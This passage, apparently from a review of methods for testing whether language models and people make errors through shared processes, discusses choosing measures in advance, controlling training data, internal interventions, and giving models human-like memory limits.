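| Comparable disruptions change the errors of people and models in the same way | likely | unlikely | possible |
| With the same memory limits, people and models make the same kinds of mistake | likely | unlikely | possible |

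Effects absent from text are useful evidence only if researchers decide beforehand how to measure them, whether by surprisal, the similarity of internal states or the length of the chain of thought. If a researcher tries all three and reports only the best result, a match becomes more likely whichever explanation is true. Shah and colleagues warn that a good fit on one measure may not hold on another, and recommend using several measures and checking whether the results agree.

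Experiments that control the training data, like the tests suggested for belief bias, give the clearest evidence of where an error comes from. But they don't settle whether the model uses a human process, because a model can learn such a process from human mistakes, as in the subtraction example.

Internal interventions test a model's process directly, but showing that people share the mechanism also requires a comparable effect in people. Researchers can at least hurry people or make them remember something else while they work, but it is hard to decide which disruptions are comparable. Shah and colleagues note that attention heads and layers do not map neatly onto human capacities such as working memory, so researchers would need a theory of which parts correspond before running the experiment.

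A different problem is that people and models have different limits. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) says that current models predict words better than people do, partly because they remember their training text and the preceding words too well. It calls for models with more human-like memory and new experiments on people to test them against. If a shared process causes the errors, giving a model a human-like memory should make its mistakes more human in kind as well as in number. The model with four notes came closer to people's digit spans but still made different mistakes from people.

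Researchers could also adjust a model's memory limit until its errors match people's. To avoid this, they could set the limit using one task and then test whether the model predicts people's errors on another.
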